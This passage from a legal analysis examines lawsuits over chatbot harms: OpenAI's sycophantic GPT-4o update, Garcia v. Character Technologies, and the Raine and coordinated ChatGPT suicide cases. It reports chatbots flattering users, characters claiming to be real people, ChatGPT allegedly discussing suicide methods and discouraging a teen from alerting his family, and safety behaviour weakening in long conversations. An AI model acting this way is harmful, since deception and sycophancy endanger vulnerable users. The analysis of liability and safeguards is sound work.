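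On this reading, OpenAI could still be negligent. The asbestos manufacturers also lacked test results, and the Fifth Circuit counted that against them. OpenAI's published rules for its models already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic," and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. It is hard to argue that OpenAI took reasonable care if it had this rule but no way to check whether a model followed it before launch.

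Evidence that OpenAI knew of the risk dates back to 2020, when Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, was using its technology. Some Replika users became dependent on their companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the technology answered questions about suicide and eating disorders and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff argued over whether to allow such uses. Krueger told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

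On this view, the staff who knew ChatGPT's tone best then objected to the same qualities in HH that made people return, and the company gave priority to the return rate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that "performance metrics won out over vibes." They also report that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition. He told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

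That argument has weak points. The reports of the daily return figure and the Slack channel come from unnamed employees, and no lawyer has yet questioned them in public. Users also preferred HH, so the return rate may not have been decisive. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company watches whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. "Too eager" describes an irritating chatbot as well as a dangerous one, and because the memo dates from October, it cannot show what anyone was thinking in April.

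The deciding fact is what the person who approved HH had heard about it. If that person had heard only that the tone seemed off to testers, the release was careless at worst. If the approver knew that HH's flattery was likely to harm vulnerable users, and released it anyway so that more users would return each day, that would come close to conscious disregard. The former agency technologists at Georgetown asked in July 2025 who had authorized the release, and neither OpenAI nor the Times has named that person. The answer may be in the Slack channel and the records of the launch review. In June 2026, state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's documents on retention and sycophancy, according to *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe* in Tom's Hardware.

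### Whose knowledge counts as OpenAI's

Who approved the update matters less for compensation than for punishment. A company ordinarily has to pay for harm its employees negligently cause at work. Section 2332 of California's Civil Code also treats a company as having notice of what its agents know and should, with ordinary care, pass on. Model Behavior's job was to report how a model behaved, so in a negligence or failure-to-warn claim, a court would probably treat what the team knew about HH as OpenAI's knowledge, even if the message never reached an executive.

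Punitive damages require that an officer, director or managing agent had the knowledge, because California courts have long thought it unfair to punish an employer for a wrong in which it had no part. The leading case on who counts as a managing agent is the California Supreme Court's *White v. Ultramar, Inc.* (1999). Ultramar fired Thomas White, a convenience store worker, after he testified at a former manager's unemployment hearing. The company said he had stolen a soda. A jury awarded him $42,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages. The court held that a managing agent must have enough independent authority that their decisions "ultimately determine corporate policy." The power to hire and fire is not enough. The zone manager who had dismissed White met that test, so White kept the award.

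Job titles do not settle the question, since a company could otherwise escape punishment by leaving important decisions to people with modest titles. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages* (2023), a model jury instruction, cites a case that defines corporate policy as the general principles or rules a company means to follow consistently. In *Roby v. McKesson* (2009), the California Supreme Court narrowed this to formal policies that affect a substantial part of the company. The appellate law firm Horvitz & Levy calls the resulting standard "a fairly high bar" in *Court of Appeal vacates punitive damages* (2018).

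Altman is an officer, so his knowledge counts. Turley ran a product with hundreds of millions of users, so a jury could well find him a managing agent. The testers in Model Behavior probably do not qualify, because others could overrule their advice. The definition of policy also affects how a plaintiff should describe the wrong. A regular practice of overruling the testers when user numbers were good would look much more like policy than the release of one model, which may look like a single decision. Whoever set that practice would also be easier to treat as a managing agent.

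The warning must also have reached that person. In one case Horvitz & Levy describe, a managing agent named Boland made the final decision to fire an employee on the recommendation of subordinates. An appeals court threw out the punitive damages because nothing showed that Boland knew of any malice on their part. OpenAI could make the same argument if an executive approved HH after hearing only that its tone was slightly off. Approval after the fact counts as ratification only if the company's leaders actually know what was done and how outrageous it was.

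It is easier to prove what OpenAI's leaders knew after the withdrawal than before it. By then Altman had publicly called more than one update too sycophantic, and on May 2 the company wrote that such behavior could raise safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. GPT-4o nevertheless remained the default until August. OpenAI would answer that it was working on the problem throughout. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, briefed staff in June on protecting vulnerable users, and GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o. Fixing a problem slowly does not obviously amount to conscious disregard. A jury would want to know whether OpenAI had a safer version it could have used in the meantime and, if so, why it did not use it.

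### From a training objective to an intention

A plaintiff might try to avoid these questions about who knew what by pointing to the training itself. OpenAI chose to reward answers that users liked, and the model learned to flatter them. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) argues more generally that every machine learning system begins with an objective a person specified, so its output always reflects human intentions, even when nobody could have predicted the words. He quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it "nonsense to pretend that you do not intend" the means you take to your chosen end.

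Anscombe's principle covers means that a person knowingly adopts. If someone at OpenAI had decided to bring users back by flattering them, the flattery would be intentional, whatever they called it. According to the published accounts, however, engineers rewarded the model for winning approval, and it learned in training that flattery won approval. To the engineers, the flattery was a side effect, and an unwelcome one under the company's own rules. People can still be culpable for a side effect they foresee, but because of what they knew rather than what they intended.

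A choice of reward signal does not by itself prove malice, because a company can intend its chatbot to flatter users without intending to harm them. A flattering answer about a business plan usually injures nobody, and even a company that wanted a flattering chatbot would not necessarily intend for a user to stop taking medication.

Hilbert accepts much of this. He compares a language model to a die with a huge number of sides. The maker of an ordinary die intends the range of possible results but no particular one, unlike the maker of a one-sided die, who intends the result of every roll. He therefore grades responsibility by how specific the intention was and by what the maker knew or should have known about the rare, harmful outcomes. That is sensible, but it means the case still depends on what the developer knew. It has to, because every model has an objective, and if choosing one were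 enough to prove intent, a developer who had tested carefully would be as guilty as one who had ignored every warning.

An objective is still useful evidence. It shows what a company valued enough to reward, makes a related failure easier to foresee, and weakens any claim that the flattery had no apparent cause.

OpenAI's choice of HH from among the finished candidates is better evidence of what the company knew than its choice of reward signal. An engineer who adds a thumbs-up signal can only predict how the model will change, but the person who approved HH could have talked to it first. Staff also considered how often users returned when they compared the candidates, while no public evidence shows that OpenAI trained GPT-4o directly on whether users came back each day.

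## Garcia v. Character Technologies: whether a chatbot is a product and its output protected speech

Chatbot makers have tried to get lawsuits dismissed before a jury can weigh what they knew. They have argued that their software is a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment protects its output. A federal court in Florida considered both arguments in May 2025, in a suit over the death of a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters.

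### What the complaint alleged

Sewell Setzer III began using the app in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. The defendants were Character Technologies, which runs the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google. Both founders had worked at Google and returned there in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

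Garcia alleged that the app's design encouraged attachment. Characters stuttered, said "Uhm" and appeared to be typing, and many insisted when asked that they were real people. The app did not confirm users' ages, and until August 2024 it was rated for ages 12 and up. The company also marketed its chatbots as "AI that feels alive," according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*, which presents the plaintiff's side. Setzer talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of them, and he quit his basketball team. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. Garcia also alleged that the company used her son's data to hold his attention so that it could collect more.

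In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they plausibly amount to a legal claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether the app caused Setzer's death, or whether anyone at either company knew it was dangerous.

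### When an app counts as a product

Florida allows strict liability only for a defective "product." The rule its courts follow gives examples, including a car and a water heater, but does not define the term. Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products. In one case Conway cited, a mother claimed that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. She lost on this point because the alleged harm came from the game's expressive content. In another, someone hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app rather than any idea it conveyed.

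Garcia's complaint contained both kinds of allegation. She objected to content, namely sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She also objected that the app had no age check, no way to report a problem and no way to exclude indecent material, and that its makers had programmed human mannerisms into the characters. Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." She accepted that the conversations might have harmed Setzer, but reasoned that they were possible only because of the alleged defects.

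This distinction is close to the one Judge Kuhl drew between design and content in the social media cases. It works best for age checks, because a company can verify a user's age without changing the content of any conversation. It works less well for mannerisms, since "Uhm" is something the character says. For sycophancy, a plaintiff would have to locate the defect in the training, for example in a reward signal that favored agreement or a test the company skipped, and Judge Conway had no such allegation to rule on.

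In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman argues that the distinction makes no sense. He says that product liability covers physical goods, that online services are never goods, and that nobody can describe an app's defects without describing what the app expresses. That last point is true of the mannerisms, but a missing report button can be described without quoting any dialogue. Even if his argument had succeeded, Garcia's negligence claim would have remained.

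### Whether the output is speech

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim, because users have a right to receive the characters' speech. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights. She compared the company to a beer vendor whom the U.S. Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law against selling beer to young men.

She then asked whether the output was speech at all. The defendants had compared it to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, but in her view they had not explained how a chatbot resembles them. She turned to a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media platforms select posts. An algorithm written to remove posts with a certain view carries out its owner's choice of message. Barrett wondered whether the same is true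 of an algorithm that shows each user "whatever the algorithm thinks the user will like," or of an AI tool told to remove "hateful" posts. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the AI tool's, and she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage."

The judge only declined to rule that the chatbot's outputs were protected speech, and the defendants could have raised the argument again once there was evidence. The legal news service Mealey's incorrectly reported in *Judge* (2025) that she had found the outputs "are not protected speech."

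Barrett's example of an algorithm that shows people whatever they will like nearly describes engagement optimization. A company that trains a chatbot to say whatever brings users back will find it harder to argue that it chose a message.

Goldman thinks strings of words are plainly speech, and that the real question is who is speaking. Two digital rights groups argue in CDT and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) that developers express themselves when they select training data, tell raters what to reward and write a chatbot's standing instructions. They argue that users also express themselves, through their prompts, and have a right to receive what they ask for. In the groups' view, a speaker does not need perfect control over a message to have a right to it. They point to ELIZA, an early chatbot whose programmer, Joseph Weizenbaum, wrote its rules by hand. Like today's developers, he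 could not have known everything his chatbot would say, because its replies depended on what people typed.

This is a better argument than the analogies Conway rejected, but it weakens a company's defense against the accusation that it exploits its users. If a character's affection is the developer's own expression, the developer will struggle to describe it as an accident of training.

### The risk to fiction

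Much of what happens on Character.AI is fiction, and users may want a character to be lovesick, jealous or cruel. The free speech group FIRE (2025) warned that Conway's ruling conflicted with a long line of decisions rejecting suits against musicians, game developers, publishers and broadcasters over ideas that allegedly caused harm. If a company had to pay whenever a vulnerable person took a story literally, writers would have reason to avoid dark subjects. Goldman also cites an Illinois ruling that rejected claims of addiction to the game platform Roblox. The court thought "addictive" seemed to be just another way of saying the game's interactive features were engaging.

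These precedents are a serious obstacle to any claim based on the story itself. They protect a company less where the alleged wrong lies outside the story. Unlike a novel, a chatbot can reply to a particular user in distress and tell him that its character is a real person. A court could hold a company liable for failing to check ages, or for letting characters deny that they are software, without holding it liable for the romance or cruelty in the story. But characters who keep admitting to being software make the fiction worse, so even this remedy would affect the story to some extent.

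### What Google allegedly knew

Garcia claimed that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. The claim required an underlying wrong, substantial assistance and actual knowledge. Constructive knowledge or recklessness is not enough. Google argued that nobody could aid and abet a strict liability tort, which requires no knowledge. Conway disagreed because a helper may still know that a product is defective.

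The allegations about Google's knowledge go back to 2021, when Shazeer and De Freitas were engineers there and wanted to release LaMDA, a language model built for conversation. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Its employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's words. The two engineers left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later, using a model that Garcia alleged Google had invented and first built.

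A plaintiff may prove actual knowledge with circumstantial evidence. Conway relied on a Ponzi scheme case in which an appeals court let a claim against a bank proceed, partly because the bank's own investigator had found unusual activity in the fraudster's accounts. Merely disregarding warning signs would not have been enough. She thought Google's internal research, if the allegations were true, likewise supported a plausible inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

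That inference has several weaknesses. The employees were concerned about how people read machine-written text in general, which falls far short of knowing that a particular app endangered teenagers. Character.AI was also a later product than LaMDA, which Google had declined to release. Goldman notes that Google might have shown that it or Character Technologies had dealt with the problem after 2021, which would undercut actual knowledge. But the refusal to release LaMDA was a company decision, so the concerns had evidently reached someone with authority. Garcia would have needed documents or testimony connecting that decision to what Google knew about the app.

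Conway pointed to Google's cloud computing services as the assistance. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court had refused to hold Twitter liable for a terrorist group's use of the platform, which the group used as anyone else could. Garcia, by contrast, alleged that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies and that the company could not have run its model without them.

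Conway also allowed a separate claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component, the underlying model. That claim does not require actual knowledge. Goldman worries that it could make any developer strictly liable for what other companies build on its model, although Conway relied on allegations that Google had participated substantially in integrating its model.

### The other claims

Conway dismissed only one of Garcia's claims outright. The table gives her reasoning on those that bear most on knowledge and design.

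| Claim | Conway's reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The companies had no custody of Setzer, but they allegedly knew of the risks, released the app anyway and were able to control the danger | Proceeds |
| Failure to warn | Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known the dangers; she did not have to show a history of heeding warnings | Proceeds |
| Deceptive and unfair practices | Characters insisted they were real, and Setzer allegedly believed them | Proceeds |
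| Unjust enrichment | The defendants allegedly received subscription fees and personal data, and access to the app may not have been adequate payment for the data | Proceeds |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Such a claim typically requires offensive physical contact, and the conduct was not directed at Garcia | Dismissed |

The negligence ruling matters most for other cases because it rests on foreseeable risk. The warning claim would have been harder to win at trial. Goldman asks whether a parent who did not use the app would have seen a warning in it.

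### Section 230 and a company's own words

Conway's order does not mention Section 230, the main defense in the social media cases. The statute covers only content that someone else supplied, and a chatbot's replies come from the company's own model. As FIRE recounts, courts have read the statute broadly since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), so that it can protect even a service that knew about an unlawful post. If courts applied it to chatbot makers in the same way, evidence of what a company knew would be useless to many plaintiffs.

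A defendant could answer that users supply much of the content. People on Character.AI write the name, description and definition of their custom characters, and CDT and EFF regard some chatbot output as primarily the user's expression. They made that argument about the First Amendment, but a company could adapt it to Section 230. Garcia, however, alleged that even custom characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data. Goldman suggests that the defendants stressed listeners' rights partly to avoid saying who publishes the output, which left them free to deny being publishers in defamation cases. A company would have trouble arguing under Section 230 that the output is someone else's content if it had claimed that output as its own expression under the First Amendment.

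Two 2026 rulings involving Google illustrate why it could matter whether a company's own system or other people produced the content at issue. In July, Google failed to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements that its AI had made about him, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In September, a California federal judge held that Section 230 barred claims over fraudulent cryptocurrency apps that other people had supplied to Google's store, as reported in Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The legal claims also differed, so the contrast is only suggestive.

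### The settlement and later rulings

The defendants asked to appeal Conway's order immediately. She refused in July 2025, noting that the case would go forward even if an appeals court reversed her, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025). She had also declined to consider outside briefs on the request, according to Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025).

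Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google, according to a January 7, 2026, filing described in Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Other families also settled. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No jury decided whether the design had caused Setzer's death or what Google had known. Calvert writes in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (2026) that the settlements also leave open whether chatbots are products and whether their output is speech. He believes the output is speech, and that protecting it would defeat most injury claims unless a plaintiff could meet the demanding test for incitement.

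Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cited "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would shut down the platform if it found no suitable buyer. When a chatbot's maker is insolvent, claims against a wealthier partner become more important, and an aiding-and-abetting claim requires proof of the partner's actual knowledge.

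Conway's order does not bind other judges. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats it as confirmation that courts are extending the analysis of design from social media to AI systems, but one preliminary ruling is weak support for that claim. On speech, the closest later decision concerns social media feeds. In August 2026 a California federal judge refused to block a state law that requires parental consent before companies show children algorithmic feeds. The judge held that algorithms which predict what users will find "interesting" are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. That holding helps plaintiffs who object to optimization itself, but it may not extend to chatbots, which compose their own sentences rather than arrange other people's posts.

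The same disputes are now before a Florida federal court in three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT cannot be a product, let alone a defective one (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). One victim's widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

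## Raine and the coordinated ChatGPT cases: failure to warn applied to a chatbot

The plaintiffs in a group of 33 lawsuits in San Francisco blame ChatGPT for suicides, a killing and episodes of psychosis. They argue, among other things, that OpenAI should have warned people about its product. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, and the filings in their case give the most detailed account of what OpenAI allegedly knew.

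### Thirty-three suits before one judge

*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* is a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP No. 5431), the arrangement California also used for the social media suits. One judge handles the pretrial work for similar cases from different counties, while each plaintiff keeps a separate claim. Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated the first twelve cases on February 3, 2026, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her, opposed it. Murphy paused all twelve cases until a trial judge took over. During the pause, nobody could file discovery motions or continue challenges to the pleadings, the documents that set out each side's claims and defenses.

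The petition for coordination discussed eight of the twelve cases. Five concern deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026): Adam Raine was 16, Amaurie Lacey 17, Zane Shamblin 23, Joshua Enneking 26 and Joseph Ceccanti 48. The plaintiffs in the other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, are alive. All eight suits allege a dangerous design and a failure to warn, and they blame the same features, including memory, humanlike mannerisms and sycophancy.

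Four of the eight also rely on negligence per se, which lets a violation of a safety law serve as proof of carelessness. The petition cites California's laws on involuntary manslaughter and on aiding a suicide. The law on aiding a suicide covers only deliberate acts, so it requires far more than proof that OpenAI should have known of a risk.

In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits that it expected to join the proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. The plaintiffs in the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis, from which they are recovering. By December 1 Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

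The court appears to have issued no public ruling on the pleadings or discovery order yet, and to have set no trial date. OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is a service. If Schulman agrees, the strict liability claims will probably fail, and the negligent failure-to-warn claims might need rewriting. In March 2024, Judge Kuhl rejected a "non-product" negligent failure-to-warn count in the social media cases but let the plaintiffs redraft it (Los Angeles Superior Court, *Defendants’ Demurrer to Claims for Sex and Age Discrimination*, 2024). A negligent failure-to-warn claim eventually reached the K.G.M. jury.

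### The Raines' claims

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. By late autumn he was telling it about his loneliness and his thoughts of suicide. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents allege in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and offered to help him write a farewell letter. They also allege that when he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign so that someone would stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to.

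The Raines are suing OpenAI and Sam Altman. They claim design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. They are also suing for unfair competition and wrongful death, and bringing a survival action, which lets a family pursue claims the dead person would have had.

To win compensation for a failure to warn, the family may need to show only that OpenAI should have known of the risk. TIME reported that their lawyers must prove OpenAI was aware of the risks and disregarded them, but that is roughly the standard for punitive damages. Their evidence covers both ChatGPT's danger to users in general and signs that Adam himself was in trouble.

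### Knowledge of a danger to users in general

The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o in May 2024, a day before a Google event. Altman allegedly overruled staff who wanted more time to look for ways the model could cause harm. If true, this is evidence of carelessness, but it does not show what longer testing would have found.

OpenAI's later test scores are more informative. The Raines cite figures from a document OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o had a perfect score on requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent a single message, but it scored 73.5 percent in conversations with several turns. The Raines infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with single messages. The longer conversations may also have contained harder requests, so length might not explain the whole difference.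 Still, a chatbot needs testing over several turns because it is designed for conversation, and Adam's conversations with ChatGPT went on for months.

On August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions." It said ChatGPT might mention a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that violated its rules many messages later. OpenAI said it had learned this "over time," without giving a date. If staff knew before April 11, OpenAI had actual knowledge of a danger very close to the one the Raines describe. If they learned it afterward, the family can argue that the danger was knowable, because testing longer conversations would have revealed it. Internal test reports could settle the date, so they are among the most important documents for the plaintiffs to obtain.

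Other parts of the complaint are weaker. The Raines quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o gave "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers, but the company was explaining an update it began releasing 13 days after Adam died. Earlier versions may have had the same fault, but the admission is not direct evidence about the ones he used. The complaint also alleges, "on information and belief," that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises after May 2024. Plaintiffs use that phrase for claims they believe but cannot yet prove.

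### Signs that one user was in danger

OpenAI also had information about Adam himself. According to the first complaint, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, its monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in his messages, and ChatGPT itself mentioned suicide 1,275 times. The amended complaint alleges that by March 2025 he was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day, often past 2 a.m., and that 67 percent of his conversations touched on mental health. He also uploaded photographs of his injuries, which the system allegedly recognized. OpenAI never ended any of his conversations, although ChatGPT routinely refused requests for copyrighted text.

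It is uncertain whether an automated flag counts as the company's knowledge. California law attributes agents' knowledge to their company, but a classifier is not an employee. OpenAI's investigators were not searching conversations for signs of self-harm at the time, according to the New York Times, so perhaps no person saw the flags. If so, OpenAI could deny actual knowledge, but it would have more trouble denying constructive knowledge, since it had built a system to detect self-harm and could have assigned someone to read the results.

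OpenAI could also argue that flags are unreliable, and a single flag is. In the earlier example, a condition affects one person in 10,000 and a test is right 99 percent of the time, so one flag means only about a 1 percent chance that a user has the condition. If the test's errors were independent, a second flag would raise the chance to about 50 percent and a third to 99 percent. Real errors tend to repeat, because a novelist writing about suicide may set off the same filter every day. But repeated errors are a poor explanation for 200 flags on the account of a teenager who was also sending pictures of his injuries.

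The last photograph Adam uploaded scored zero for self-harm risk on OpenAI's moderation tool. His parents see this as a failure to use months of context. The score could also help OpenAI, because the tool did not alert anyone to the emergency, which fits negligence better than conscious disregard.

The flags on Adam's account support the negligence and design claims more than the failure-to-warn claim. A company that knows its chatbot can worsen suicidal thinking has reason to warn all users before they start. But if it knows that a particular boy is planning his death, a general warning is a poor response, and a reasonable company might stop the conversation, bring in a trained person or contact a parent. Flags from many accounts, however, can establish a danger to users in general if the company counts them, and OpenAI was publishing such estimates by October 2025.

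OpenAI relies on the distinction between general and individual knowledge in defending against one of the Florida State University shooting suits. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make about Adam, who told ChatGPT explicitly that he was suicidal.

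### How the amended complaint changed the case

The first complaint called Adam's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices." The amended complaint also lists changes, with dates, to OpenAI's written rules on conversations about self-harm, which the company publishes in what it now calls the Model Spec.

| Date | OpenAI's written rule | The Raines' interpretation | A more favorable interpretation |
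|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide | The rule covered harmful content, not a user's account of distress |
| May 8, 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give crisis resources, but do not "change or quit the conversation" | OpenAI wanted people to keep talking | OpenAI did not want to abandon someone in a crisis |
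| February 12, 2025 | Treat self-harm as a risky situation that needs extra care, outside the list of disallowed content | OpenAI weakened its protection again | ChatGPT still "must not encourage or enable self-harm" |

The changes are strong evidence that OpenAI had thought about the danger. The February document listed "providing self-harm instructions" as a way the assistant might cause harm by following a user's request, so OpenAI would find it hard to claim that nobody there had foreseen such a conversation.

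The passages that the Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, relies on are weaker evidence of why OpenAI changed the rules. Edelson told TIME that the company had made an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement," but the passages do not mention engagement. In their complaint, the Raines infer the motive largely from timing, since the May 2024 rules appeared five days before GPT-4o. A memo connecting the new rules to session length or return rates would greatly strengthen the case for punitive damages. Without one, OpenAI can say it made a clinical judgment, perhaps a bad one, about how to treat people in distress.

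It is also unclear whether the February change affected Adam. His use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, and his messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. But ChatGPT had begun discussing suicide methods with him in January, before the change, so his worsening condition could explain the increase. A written rule also affects a chatbot only if engineers train or instruct the model to follow it. OpenAI's rules prohibited sycophancy, but ChatGPT flattered people anyway. The Raines would need training records to show that the model changed when the rules did.

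### OpenAI's answer

In a court response on November 25, 2025, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but said that a full reading of his chats showed ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Its lawyers wrote that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that Adam had told the chatbot he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it.

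Lawler reports in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations* that the company blamed the harm on Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT." OpenAI's terms bar teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and bar anyone from bypassing its safeguards or using it for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI also invoked Section 230.

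OpenAI also argued that Adam had failed to heed warnings or get help, and that other people had failed to respond to his "obvious signs of distress," according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Edelson replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act." *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* reports that the company also said the excerpts in the original complaint needed more context. It gave the court more chats under seal, so the public knows the conversations mainly from the parts each side has chosen to quote.

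The terms of use are probably the weakest part of this defense. California's jury instructions on design defect and failure to warn cover misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee, and a company that prohibits using its chatbot for suicide has evidently foreseen that somebody might try. The claim that Adam evaded the safeguards is stronger. OpenAI's lawyers say he repeatedly disguised his intentions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. If he did, jurors may think the company took reasonable precautions that he defeated. But the complaint quotes messages in which he stated his intentions plainly.

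The hundred referrals are better evidence for OpenAI. They suggest that ChatGPT often did what a careful designer would want, and a person who ignored them might also have ignored a warning label. But a hotline referral is not a warning about the product, because it would not tell Adam or his parents that ChatGPT's safeguards could fail in a long conversation. If both sides' counts are right, ChatGPT also mentioned suicide roughly a dozen times for every referral.

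Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts raise a serious question about causation, and the complaint itself quotes him saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. As the K.G.M. verdict illustrates, ChatGPT need not have been the only cause, but jurors would still have to find that it was a substantial one. Arguing that others missed obvious signs could hurt OpenAI's defense, because his family saw him for part of each day, while OpenAI's system was receiving his private thoughts for almost four hours a day.

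### The Soelberg ruling and the particular risk

On August 5, 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to GPT-4o, which allegedly confirmed his belief that his mother and others were plotting against him. First County Bank sued in state court on behalf of Adams's estate, and that case is part of the San Francisco proceeding. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court over his suicide.

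OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the Lyons case because the state suit was so similar. Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one, partly because failure to warn depends on a defendant's knowledge, "actual or constructive, of the risk," and the risk that Soelberg would hurt himself may differ from the risk that he would hurt his mother. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes the passage.

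Seeborg decided only whether the federal case should wait, not what OpenAI knew or whether it should have warned anyone. But defendants can use his reasoning to argue that evidence OpenAI knew ChatGPT flattered people does not by itself prove it knew the chatbot could deepen a delusion, encourage a suicide or contribute to a killing. Each plaintiff may have to show that the particular danger was at least knowable.

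The strength of each claim also depends on when the death occurred. When Adam Raine died, OpenAI had published research linking heavy use to loneliness and dependence, but it had not yet dealt with the April update. By the time Soelberg and his mother died, the company had publicly acknowledged that sycophancy could raise mental health concerns. When Mathias Habib died in April 2026, it had also admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and had published estimates of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning. The later suicide cases therefore have stronger evidence of what OpenAI knew, though not necessarily of causation. Adams's estate has a harder warning claim to prove than her son's estate does, because OpenAI's statements concerned users' own mental health, not violence toward others.

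### Would a warning have helped?

Plaintiffs who prove that OpenAI should have given a warning must also show that the warning would have changed the outcome. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) studied part of this problem in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* by simulating conversations between a chatbot and a perfectly rational user.

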